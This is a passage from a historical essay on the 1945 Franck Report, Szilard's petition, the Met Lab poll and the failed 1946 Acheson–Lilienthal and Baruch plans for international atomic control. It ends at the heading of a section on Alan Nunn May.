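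The Met Lab in Chicago had worked out how to make plutonium in reactors, and by the spring of 1945 the production reactors were running in Washington State. While the staff at Los Alamos still had to finish two kinds of bomb and test one of them, which CERN Courier describes as a race against the clock, many of the Chicago scientists had little urgent work left and had time to think about the post-war world. Szilard, who worked at the Met Lab, had already started. That spring he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, the incoming Secretary of State, but according to the Nuclear Museum, Byrnes flatly refused to share it with President Truman.

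In May Stimson, the Secretary of War, had set up the Interim Committee to advise on the use of the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. Its members were nearly all civilians, and a Scientific Panel advised them: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) summarises the meeting of 31 May, at which the members agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by the workers' houses. The next day they recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. On 2 June Compton briefed his staff on the committee's findings, and Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* credits this briefing with the burst of activity that followed.

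One result was a committee under James Franck, formerly of Göttingen. The other members were the physicists Donald Hughes, J. C. Stearns and Szilard, the chemists Glenn Seaborg and Eugene Rabinowitch, and J. J. Nickson, a medical doctor. Rabinowitch drafted their report, dated 11 June. He later said that Franck and Szilard were responsible for its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

### The committee's reasoning

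In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began by saying that they claimed no authority on national or international policy, but that they belonged to a small group of citizens who knew of a danger unknown to the rest of mankind. They thought they could no longer disclaim responsibility for their discoveries as earlier scientists had, because this danger was so much greater than any from earlier discoveries.

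Franck and his colleagues, like Bohr, expected the American monopoly to be short. They argued that Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could repeat the American work within a few years, however hard the United States tried to hide it. They also thought that buying up uranium would not preserve the monopoly, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and almost certainly had ore of its own. General Groves disagreed. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that Groves was secretly trying to corner foreign ores and thought this mattered even more than secrecy for keeping the monopoly.

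In April, Groves (1945) had argued in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. Franck's committee replied that building more and better bombs could not prevent a surprise attack, because an enemy could hide bombs in all the major American cities and set them off together. The United States was unusually exposed because so much of its industry and population was concentrated in a few urban areas. The committee estimated that an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy most of what stood on 500 square miles.

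Without an international agreement, the only protection the committee could think of was to scatter the country's cities and factories. They admitted that this would be staggeringly difficult. (They also gave the area of the United States as six million square miles, about twice the true figure. The edited text published later, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), has three million.)

The committee thought that every other country would dread nuclear war too, so that only a lack of trust stood in the way of an agreement. If the United States secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it on Japan, other countries would doubt that it wanted the weapon abolished. The committee compared the bomb to the "rocket bomb", the indiscriminate weapon that Germany had fired at London. A censor later inked out a blunter sentence, which Wellerstein deciphered in the original in 2014. In it, the committee warned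 that surprise use "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany", although Wellerstein isn't certain of the word "nascent".

The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could then say that it had this weapon, had not used it and was willing to renounce it under proper supervision. The committee did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards, but it wanted approval from the United Nations and the American public first, and perhaps an ultimatum telling the Japanese to surrender or evacuate a region.

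The committee also advised that, if leaders thought an agreement was impossible, the United States should put off even a demonstration, because other countries would work less hard on a bomb if they had to guess whether one was feasible. It expected new production methods to give the United States a large stockpile in five or six years, and wanted to delay the race at least until then. It conceded that this might fail if Congress would not pay for work it had never seen succeed, or if the secrecy made other countries suspicious.

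### National interest and humanity

The Franck Report contains very little humanitarian protest. The committee wrote that their advice in the pessimistic case held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". They mentioned the mass killing of civilians mainly as something the American public might object to. They even claimed that Russia and China valued human life less than the peoples of Western Europe and America did. They asked Stimson to weigh American lives in the current war against American lives in a later one.

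If the Franck Report was right, Stimson hardly had to choose between the nation and humanity, because the agreement that protected Chicago would also protect Moscow. Its signers disagreed with the Interim Committee about how far ahead to look when judging what was good for the United States. They may have picked the arguments most likely to persuade a Secretary of War. Three weeks later Szilard, one of the signers, based a petition on "purely moral considerations", so at least he had reasons that he had mostly kept out of the report.

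The two interests also coincide only if an agreement is possible. If none was possible, the committee's advice to the government was to build the largest secret lead it could. This would have spared Japanese cities from atomic attack, but otherwise it was advice for winning an arms race, and an internationalist would probably have found little to like in that.

### The Scientific Panel's answer

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save, and that without its use in this war the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. Burr adds that Compton nevertheless urged Stimson to study the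 report.

Krepon (2011) writes that Stimson and his advisers found the recommendations unpersuasive, but the only firm evidence that the arguments reached Stimson himself is a summary that his assistant George Harrison sent him on 26 June. By then the Interim Committee had already reaffirmed its advice. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists.

On 16 June, the Scientific Panel reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that their scientific colleagues disagreed about how to use the bomb. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would damage later negotiations. Others wanted immediate military use to save American lives, and believed it would also improve international prospects, since they cared more about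 preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel's four members leaned towards military use. The only reasons they gave were that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to attacking Japan directly.

The Panel closed by saying that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. The disclaimer is reasonable in itself, and Franck's committee had opened with much the same one. But the Panel had just answered a question about Japanese politics, namely whether an explosion in a desert would make Japan surrender.

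The Panel was far better qualified to work out what a convincing demonstration would require, but it may have had none to propose because nobody had tried to design one. Wellerstein (2012) points out in *Martian perspectives* that the project's scientists put enormous effort into making the bombs deadlier and none into using them to end the war without bloodshed.

The Panel also judged a demonstration by whether it would end the war, which Franck's committee had never claimed it would do. The committee wanted one because it would help the United States reach an agreement afterwards. But the Panel did recommend telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it and asking how they might cooperate, which was closer to Bohr's proposal than anything in the Franck Report. The Interim Committee agreed that Truman should tell Stalin, which led to Truman's offhand remark at Potsdam.

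On 27 June Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, broke with the other members of the Interim Committee and asked for a preliminary warning to Japan so that the United States could keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation".

### The Met Lab poll

In July, Compton had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the Chicago scientists. According to *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels 1945), eight section chiefs showed people the questions individually, and each voter put a number in an envelope. About 250 people could have taken part and 150 did. Daniels dated the vote to Thursday, 18 July, but the 18th was a Wednesday, so the day is unclear.

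| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Hold an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then give another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
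| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option is also the most ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could be an explosion over empty ground or an attack on a city, and Daniels did not define it or "full use". Gizmodo quotes JF Ptak, who put the poll online for its 65th anniversary, as saying that the results seemed to suit whoever was interpreting them. For example, adding up the first three options shows that 87 per cent accepted full use of the bomb if Japan held out, while adding up the last four shows that 85 per cent did not want to start with it.

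None of the poll's five options mentioned the Soviet Union or an international agreement, so the poll did not measure how many people accepted Franck's main argument. Three people voted to keep the bomb secret, which his committee had recommended if no agreement was possible.

### Szilard's petition

By then Szilard had given up on official channels. His first draft, dated 3 July and printed as *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (1945), called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He reminded Truman that American planes were already bombing Japanese cities by methods Americans had condemned when Germany used them on England. He asked him not to use the bomb "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed this version.

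In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (1945), Szilard told colleagues at other sites that the petition had only a small chance of influencing events, but he wanted a large number of scientists to go on record. He wrote that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though those Germans would have risked their freedom or their lives. The scientists, he added, would risk only the displeasure of some of their superiors.

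Those superiors were displeased. Groves already had Szilard under surveillance, and Portside reports that on the same day Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser to ask how to deal with Szilard. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that separated uranium, the petition spread quickly until the military authorities stopped it. According to the Nuclear Museum, they argued that it revealed that a usable weapon existed.

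Szilard rewrote the text to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July. He dropped the passage about ruthlessness and asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, he asked the president to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard also added a warning that American cities would be in constant danger if rival powers held such weapons without control, which brought his moral petition somewhat closer to the argument of the Franck Report.

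The compromise weakened the petition. On 26 July the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded Japan's surrender and set out terms, but did not mention the atomic bomb or promise to keep the emperor. Japan did not accept. A president who had read the petition could have claimed to have met its main condition, though Szilard would surely have disputed that the terms were detailed enough.

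Szilard and 69 others signed the petition in Chicago, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History counts another 67 signatures at Oak Ridge. The Chicago signers ranged from a technician to Eugene Wigner, but included only two members of Franck's committee, Szilard and Nickson.

Edward Teller, who was at Los Alamos, refused to sign Szilard's petition. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) admitted that he worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and that he had no hope of clearing his conscience. He did not believe that anyone could outlaw one particular weapon. He thought the only hope was to convince people that the next war would be fatal, and that for this purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing". He argued that the accident of having worked out this "dreadful thing" gave the scientists no special right to a say in its use,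 and that their duty was to get the facts to the public as soon as the military situation allowed.

Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of the letter with a note saying he believed they agreed, at least on the main points. Decades later he said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition and that he was ashamed of it. Oppenheimer may well have influenced him, but Teller gives his own reasons in the letter, and nothing in it suggests he was obeying reluctantly. In his memoirs he conceded that Szilard had been right about the scientists' special responsibility. He also wrote that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and told Truman.

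Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima. The file in the National Archives also contains two later lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of their jobs ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials probably used the lists to retaliate. If he is right, Szilard had underestimated what his colleagues were risking.

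### How the forecasts turned out

The committee predicted the length of the American monopoly almost exactly. It wrote that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start once they knew about the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The committee was partly lucky, since it had assumed that Soviet scientists would repeat the work themselves and did not know how much spies were helping them. It also guessed that rivals might draw even in eight to ten years, but the Soviet Union did not match the American number of warheads until the late 1970s.

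The arms race began about when the Franck committee had predicted, with Beria's appointment to run the Soviet bomb project soon after Hiroshima. But the committee had also predicted that without an international agreement, even a harmless demonstration of the bomb would start a race, so we can't conclude from the timing that the surprise attack caused it.

Their forecast about Japan looks much worse. They doubted that the first bombs would be enough to break its will or ability to resist, but Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima. Historians disagree about how much the bombs and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed. The published text of the report omits this forecast. Wellerstein doesn't list the cut among the censor's changes, and it is unclear who made it.

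The committee also expected Americans to turn against the weapon once they understood it. The National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* reports an October 1945 poll in which nearly 70 per cent said that nobody should ever use atomic weapons again. But the committee had thought the public might object to first use, and in August about 85 per cent told Gallup that they approved of the bombings.

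The committee's largest error may have been about deterrence. Its members feared that a rival would find a surprise attack overwhelmingly tempting, even against a country with more bombs. No nuclear power attacked another in this way during the Cold War. That is only one case, and luck may have played a part, but the committee gave far too little weight to the possibility that fear of retaliation would restrain both sides.

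### Would a demonstration have worked?

Historians still disagree about what could have made Japan surrender without an atomic attack. Burr sets out the main positions. Gar Alperovitz argues that American leaders knew softer terms and a Soviet declaration of war would have been enough. Herbert Bix thinks the Japanese leadership would probably not have surrendered even if Truman had clarified the emperor's status. Richard Frank cites an Allied intelligence estimate from July 1945 that the Japanese army would accept only a surrender that let it rise again.

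The events of August 1945 suggest that a demonstration alone would not have made Japan surrender. Hirohito decided to accept the Allied terms on the night of 9 August, after the destruction of Hiroshima, the Soviet declaration of war and the bombing of Nagasaki. His government had not surrendered in the three days after Hiroshima, so it is hard to believe that an explosion on an empty island would have persuaded it. A demonstration might have helped alongside softer terms and Soviet entry into the war, but those would probably have been the main reasons for surrender.

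Defenders of the bombing add that a dud would have encouraged Japan to fight on and that very few bombs were ready. But a failed demonstration would not have forced an immediate invasion, because the first landing was planned for 1 November. It would have used up a bomb and taken some weeks, while a great many people were dying in the war.

Franck's committee cared more about the effect on the Soviet Union. Burr cites Martin Sherwin's observation that the committee and Truman's advisers both assumed an atomic attack on Japan would shock the Russians. The advisers hoped the shock would make Moscow easier to deal with, while the committee thought it would destroy trust.

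Both groups probably exaggerated. Stalin already knew about the project, and he had more reason to worry about who owned the bomb than about how it was first used. A demonstration would have left the United States with the same monopoly. If anything could have changed Soviet policy, it would have been an American offer to give up the monopoly on terms Stalin could accept, and the committee had only preliminary suggestions for those terms.

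## The plan for international control of atomic energy, 1945–1946

Franck's committee had asked for an international agreement but said little about its terms. Seven months after Hiroshima, a group that included Oppenheimer wrote detailed terms, and a stricter version became official American policy. By the end of 1946 the negotiations had failed.

### The scientists' movement

Before Hiroshima, the Chicago scientists could argue about the bomb only in secret, with officials who mostly ignored them. After the bombing they could argue in public, and in the autumn of 1945 they and their colleagues at the other wartime sites formed local associations. These combined as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. In December Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, helped start the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago. In March 1946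 Bohr, Einstein, Oppenheimer, Szilard and others contributed to *One World or None*, a short paperback that described atomic war for ordinary readers and argued for international control.

The scientists spent much of their time attacking the idea that there was an "atomic secret" that the United States could keep. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how hard this was. In September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret with other countries, although 90 per cent thought those countries would soon have the bomb anyway. The historian Jessica Wang, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, counts about thirty scientists who went to Washington between October and December and gained influence there out of proportion to their numbers.

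Most of this lobbying concerned the domestic May–Johnson bill, which the War Department backed and Congress took up in October 1945. The bill would have given the military a large part in running atomic energy. Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had all held senior wartime posts, supported it, while most of the younger scientists wanted civilians in charge. Some opponents of the military used national security arguments against it. Szilard and Lilienthal, who disliked secrecy, complained that Smyth's official history had given valuable information to the Soviet Union. Groves had approved its publication, so the complaint made the army look careless.

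The scientists largely won their campaign for civilian control when the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created a civilian commission, though the law also imposed strict secrecy and cut off cooperation even with Britain. The campaign took up time that they could have spent on international control. The historian Barton Bernstein, cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, thinks that in 1946 American scientists gave far more thought to civilian control than to their government's plans for an international agreement, and so examined those plans less critically. The timing also hurt the prospects for international control, because Republicans who sided with the military on the domestic bill tended to do the same on the international question.

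### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada publicly committed to seeking international control. That December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to study it. To prepare an American plan for the Commission, Byrnes, the Secretary of State, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, with Bush, Conant, Groves and the lawyer John McCloy as members. The committee gave the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency; three industrial executives; and Oppenheimer, who taught the others the physics and wrote most of the text.

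In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered the obvious proposal, in which every country would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. They concluded unanimously that this would not work.

The consultants' main objection to relying on inspection was that a country making fuel for power stations would do most of the same things as a country making bombs. It would mine and refine uranium, and run either separation plants or reactors that produce plutonium. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what the owners intended to do with the product, which the consultants thought hopeless at any scale. A single gaseous diffusion plant for separating uranium would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual workers as well as the instruments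 and accounts. The inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they were checking, because nobody can search for a factory whose working principle they have never heard of.

The consultants worried just as much about the inspectors. They doubted that good scientists would want a job that consisted of looking for bad faith, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads. Large numbers of foreigners asking questions in mines, factories and laboratories would cause resentment everywhere, including in the United States. A country that suspected its rivals of cheating would also have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own.

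### What the Atomic Development Authority would own

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments and giving it to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every mine and refinery. It would also own the separation plants and the plutonium reactors, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that nobody else could discover a new kind of bomb first.

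This would make violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be illegal whatever its owners planned to do with the ore, so inspectors would no longer have to prove intent. The scheme depended on uranium being the only substance found in nature in useful amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into an explosive material, but only with the help of uranium. A country would therefore have to start with uranium, and the consultants believed that rich deposits occurred only in rather special geological conditions.

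The consultants also hoped the Authority would be a good place to work. Scientists from many countries would develop power reactors and medical isotopes there, and would learn what was going on in national laboratories by collaborating with them. This was close to Bohr's hope that scientists who knew each other could help governments trust each other. The consultants added paid jobs and a practical purpose to Bohr's idea, but they assumed that Soviet scientists at the Authority would be free to talk to their foreign colleagues, which Stalin was very unlikely to allow.

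The Authority would still have had enough material and equipment to make many bombs, and a government might seize a plant on its territory. The consultants accepted that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They relied instead on a "strategic balance", in which the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one country seized the plants within its borders, the others could seize theirs, and no country would start far ahead in making bombs.

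The balance would have protected the world against a surprise attack by a single nuclear power, but not against an arms race. If the system collapsed, several countries could start making bombs at once, some of them with plants they could not have built themselves. The United States would have had to help put plutonium reactors in the Soviet Union. The consultants thought the exchange worthwhile because the American monopoly would end anyway, within five to twenty years by the estimates they had heard.

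### Denaturing

The consultants hoped to leave private companies and national governments free to build research reactors, and later power stations, using fuel leased from the Authority. For this they needed fuel that would run a reactor but would not work in a bomb. Oppenheimer suggested "denaturing" the fuel by mixing in another isotope of the same element, which a government could not remove by ordinary chemistry.

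Denaturing mostly does not work for plutonium. Adding the heavier isotopes makes a bomb harder to design, but a competent weapons programme can still make one. Denaturing works better for uranium, since most modern power stations run on uranium too dilute for a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing technically impossible, which seems too strong for uranium. But a government with a separation plant can enrich dilute uranium again, with a good part of the work already done.

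Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that denaturing was not foolproof, since a country could remove the added isotope with a large effort, and better bomb designs might one day make the mixture usable. They estimated that a government that diverted the fuel from one large power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons. Groves and some scientists criticised denaturing within weeks of publication.

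The mistake mattered because the consultants had used denaturing to decide which reactors were safe. They expected about half of atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants and the other half from reactors run by countries or companies. If the fuel in those other reactors could be used to make bombs, the Authority would have to either take them over or guard them with the sort of inspection force the consultants had rejected.

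### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

Byrnes published the report in the spring of 1946 as a basis for discussion, not as policy. Truman had chosen Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present an American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and insisted on making policy himself. He appointed friends who knew little about atomic energy to advise him.

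Baruch presented his plan on 14 June, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He kept the Authority but added punishment for violators, and proposed that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would simply ban atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed.

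| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Authority owns or leases uranium and thorium, and owns refineries, separation plants and plutonium reactors | The Authority owns or manages activities "potentially dangerous to world security" and licenses or inspects the rest | No international ownership |
| Order of stages | Raw materials, then production plants, then explosives, with the timing left to negotiation | A survey of raw materials first, with American concessions later | A ban and the destruction of all bombs first |
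| Veto | Not settled | No veto on atomic matters | The veto applies to all atomic matters |
| Punishment | Not settled; other countries may respond once they detect a violation | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly including atomic attack | Each country punishes violations under its own laws |
| American bombs | Given up at an unspecified late stage; production may continue meanwhile | Given up once control is working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

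Writers disagree about how much the Authority would have owned under Baruch's plan. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he handed mining and refining to private industry. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, includes all uranium mining in what the Authority would own and control. Baruch's wording about "potentially dangerous" activities could fit either arrangement.

The argument over the veto took up much of the negotiations, though it probably had little practical importance. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious response would be a threat of war, which other countries could make with or without the Security Council. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism in September. By then Baruch had told the American public so often that the veto was essential that he could hardly back down.

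### Going through the stages

The order of the stages mattered far more than the veto. Suppose the Soviet Union had accepted the American proposals and the Authority had taken up its duties in the order the consultants expected.

1. During the negotiations, the United States would release enough information for other governments to judge whether the plan could work. Acheson's committee estimated that this might save a well-equipped country up to a year if it was trying to build a bomb in five. The Soviet Union would give up almost nothing at this point. An American who expected the talks to fail therefore had a reason to stop before they began.

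2. Once governments had set up the Authority, the United States would give it most of the remaining scientific knowledge, but not the practical knowledge needed to build the plants or the bomb. Soviet leaders would let foreign geologists search their territory for uranium and would give up the right to mine it. After the survey, the United States would know where the Soviet uranium was and probably a good deal about the Soviet project, and it would still have its bombs and factories. It could then find some objection and leave. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Stalin had every reason to stop before the geologists arrived.

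3. The Authority would next take over production. The United States would hand over Oak Ridge and Hanford and teach the Authority's staff how to run them, and similar plants would go up in other countries. The Soviet Union would have to close or surrender any plants of its own. Here the Americans had most reason to stop, because they would be ending their monopoly on bomb material while Stalin might seize a new reactor on Soviet soil. The Soviet side would gain valuable technology, but its atomic industry would belong to an organisation that it expected the United States and its friends to control.

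4. In the last stage the United States would hand over the design of the bomb and give up the bombs themselves. The consultants did not say whether the Authority would destroy them or keep them for the United Nations. Both countries had cut their wartime armies, but the Soviet army still far outnumbered the American forces in Europe, so an American president would be giving up the weapon that he counted on to defend Western Europe.

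Stalin would get what he most wanted only at the end, when the Americans would have strong reasons to refuse. If he expected them to refuse, he had no reason to agree to the survey. Wallace made this argument to Truman in July 1946, comparing the negotiations to a card game. He said that the Russians held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, complained that the United States would go on making bombs through most of the process.

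Gromyko's plan had the same fault, but in the Soviet Union's favor. The United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, and the committee checking Soviet compliance would have answered to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Stalin could then have blocked any investigation and continued his own project.

A State Department plan of December 1945 might have helped a little by letting one stage begin before the previous one was complete, so that both sides could give something up at about the same time. But the Soviets could not take back a map of their uranium deposits once the Americans had seen it, whereas the United States could stop dismantling its bombs at any moment. A fair exchange might still have been possible, but each government would have had to trust the other's estimate of what its concessions were worth.

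### Transparency and security

Even a fair order of stages would have left another problem. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe it in general terms in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), and Zaidi and Dafoe apply it to 1946. Inspectors have to see enough to catch a secret weapons programme in time, but what they see may also help a rival attack the country that let them in. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough to catch cheating and still safe for the inspected country to allow. If no such level exists, the two sides cannot agree, even when both would prefer to avoid an arms race.

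The Soviet Union had clear reason to fear a survey that located its uranium mines and atomic plants. American planners knew so little about the country that they had great difficulty choosing targets. A plan of January 1946 listed 17 Soviet cities for atomic attack. In the following years several American generals, and for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for using or threatening force before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. The survey would have been extremely useful for such an attack. Stalin also had reason to fear foreign visitors because his government depended on controlling what its people knew.

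The Americans also had something to hide, although they risked less. The January plan assumed that 196 atomic bombs would be available, but the stockpile at the end of 1946 was around seven. Inspectors who found this out would have told Stalin how weak the American threat was. They might also have learned about Groves's secret attempt to buy up the world's uranium.

The consultants' plan did ease the trade-off in one way. Because any national uranium mine would be illegal, the Authority would need to see much less of a country's industry than an ordinary inspection force would. The consultants hoped that access could narrow further as geologists ruled out regions. But the geologists would need the right to return to any region, and foreign staff would permanently run the country's most sensitive plants. The Authority would still see what Stalin most wanted to hide.

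### The vote of December 1946

At the end of the year, ten members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report based on the American proposals, none opposed it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but it must have taken place in the Commission, because twelve members took part and the Council had only eleven in 1946. The Commission had the same eleven members and Canada, which EBSCO, a reference publisher, lists among the Commission's six permanent members.

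Williams gives the date as 31 December, while many histories give the 30th. The likeliest explanation is that the members voted on the 30th and sent their report to the Security Council the next day.

The result achieved nothing, although it looked like a large American victory. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which could block it in the Council and had no intention of joining. The talks continued without progress until the Commission gave up in 1949.

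### Who or what was to blame

Some accounts put much of the blame on Baruch. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report but rejected Baruch's version immediately because they saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. He contrasts the earlier plan's reliance on trust with Baruch's stricter enforcement.

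Baruch made the offer worse. His talk of swift punishment was threatening coming from the only country with atomic bombs, and he put the survey first without offering anything comparable in return. But the earlier plan also started with raw materials, whose control the consultants had called the Authority's first major task, and it also left the American bombs until late. Cautious interest in that plan, before anyone had asked Stalin to sign it, is weak evidence that he would have accepted it.

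The case for blaming Stalin is stronger. After Hiroshima he committed himself fully to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors throughout. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Gromyko's memory is not conclusive, but he had little to gain by admitting that the proposal he presented in 1946 could never have led to an agreement. At the end of that year the first Soviet reactor had only just started up and the first bomb test was more than two and a half years away, so Williams exaggerates in saying that Stalin was close to having a bomb. Fear of an arms race would have given Stalin plenty of reason to bargain, but he seems to have believed that he could catch up, or make up for the bomb with larger conventional forces.

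Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the plan had enough separate causes of failure that it would have failed even without one or two of them. Stalin was unwilling to agree, the stages were unfair to one side or the other, inspection was dangerous, and the two countries were already quarrelling over Eastern Europe and Iran. American support was also weaker than it looked. Many of the powerful officials who backed international control were what Zaidi and Dafoe call realists, people who put national power first, and they dropped it as soon as it became inconvenient.

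Their evidence on the American side is good. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that the United States needed either an enforceable ban or "the best, the biggest and the most" atomic weapons. He usually said the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. Officials who believed him saw little harm in letting the talks fail, and they could blame the Russians for the failure. Williams quotes Baruch's remark that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". By mid-1946 Truman had lost interest as well.

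It is less clear that the causes were separate. American officials became less willing to compromise partly because of what Stalin was doing, and the bomb and American policy contributed to Stalin's suspicions. A different Soviet leader might therefore have changed several of the conditions at once. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves mention the historian Vladislav Zubok's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. They also admit that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. But their conclusion seems right for the governments that existed in June 1946, when the Soviet Union would probably have refused even if the United States had sent a better negotiator than Baruch.

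In January 1948, Oppenheimer wrote that Soviet refusal was an essential reason for the plan's failure, but he also blamed his own government for praising openness while guarding its secrets, and for relying on United Nations committees when it should have approached Soviet leaders directly. Stimson had suggested a similar approach in September 1945, just before he retired. He wanted the Soviet Union to refrain from building a bomb, and the United States and Britain to share peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the weapon. He proposed no way to check compliance, and some who heard him present the idea to the Cabinet thought he meant to give the bomb to the Russians. A direct approach, like the one Bohr had wanted in 1944, could have shown earlier and more privately what Stalin would refuse, though by then the Soviet bomb project was well under way.

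### What influence the scientists had

The scientists had much more influence in 1946 than Franck and Szilard had the year before. Without Oppenheimer, the State Department could not have produced nearly as detailed a plan, because none of the other consultants knew enough to say which activities were dangerous. The drawback of relying on one expert was that the others could not challenge him on denaturing.

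The scientists' influence ended when Truman chose Baruch as negotiator. The appointment surprised them, and they disliked it but had no effective response. Oppenheimer might have spoken for them, but he had made a terrible impression on the president in October 1945 by saying he had blood on his own hands. Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist" and afterward kept him away from policy, apart from his work on the report. Diplomats could also be dismissive. George Kennan, an influential State Department expert on the Soviet Union, met members of the scientists' movement in the summer of 1946 and reported that they were as innocent in politics as small children.

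Kennan had a point about Soviet intentions. The scientists had explained well why every country would be safer under international control, but had thought much less about why a particular government might refuse it. However, the officials who considered themselves realists were wrong about how long the American monopoly would last, and that error made them careless about an arms race that began in earnest three years later.

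The scientists were also easy to accuse of disloyalty. Public support for international control fell after the spy revelations of February 1946. Some scientists backed away from the cause when they heard rumours that the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated alleged subversives, would look into Oak Ridge. Szilard carried on, publishing an open letter to Stalin in the *Bulletin* that called for international control and urged Stalin to speak directly to the American people. In early 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard for conducting diplomacy without authority.

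Others concluded that the Soviet government would never agree. Oppenheimer had written most of the original plan, but by the middle of 1947 he had asked Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor at the Commission, to take the United States out of the talks.

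## Scientists who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union

When Baruch and Gromyko began arguing in June 1946 over what atomic information the United States should reveal and when, the Soviet government already had much of it. At least three physicists on the Allied project had passed secrets to the Soviets on their own authority. Alan Nunn May worked on reactors in Canada, while Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. May and Hall later gave a cosmopolitan motive, one that counts people of all nations equally. But all three were communists or close to it, so it is unclear how much of their spying was due to concern for mankind.

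### Alan Nunn May

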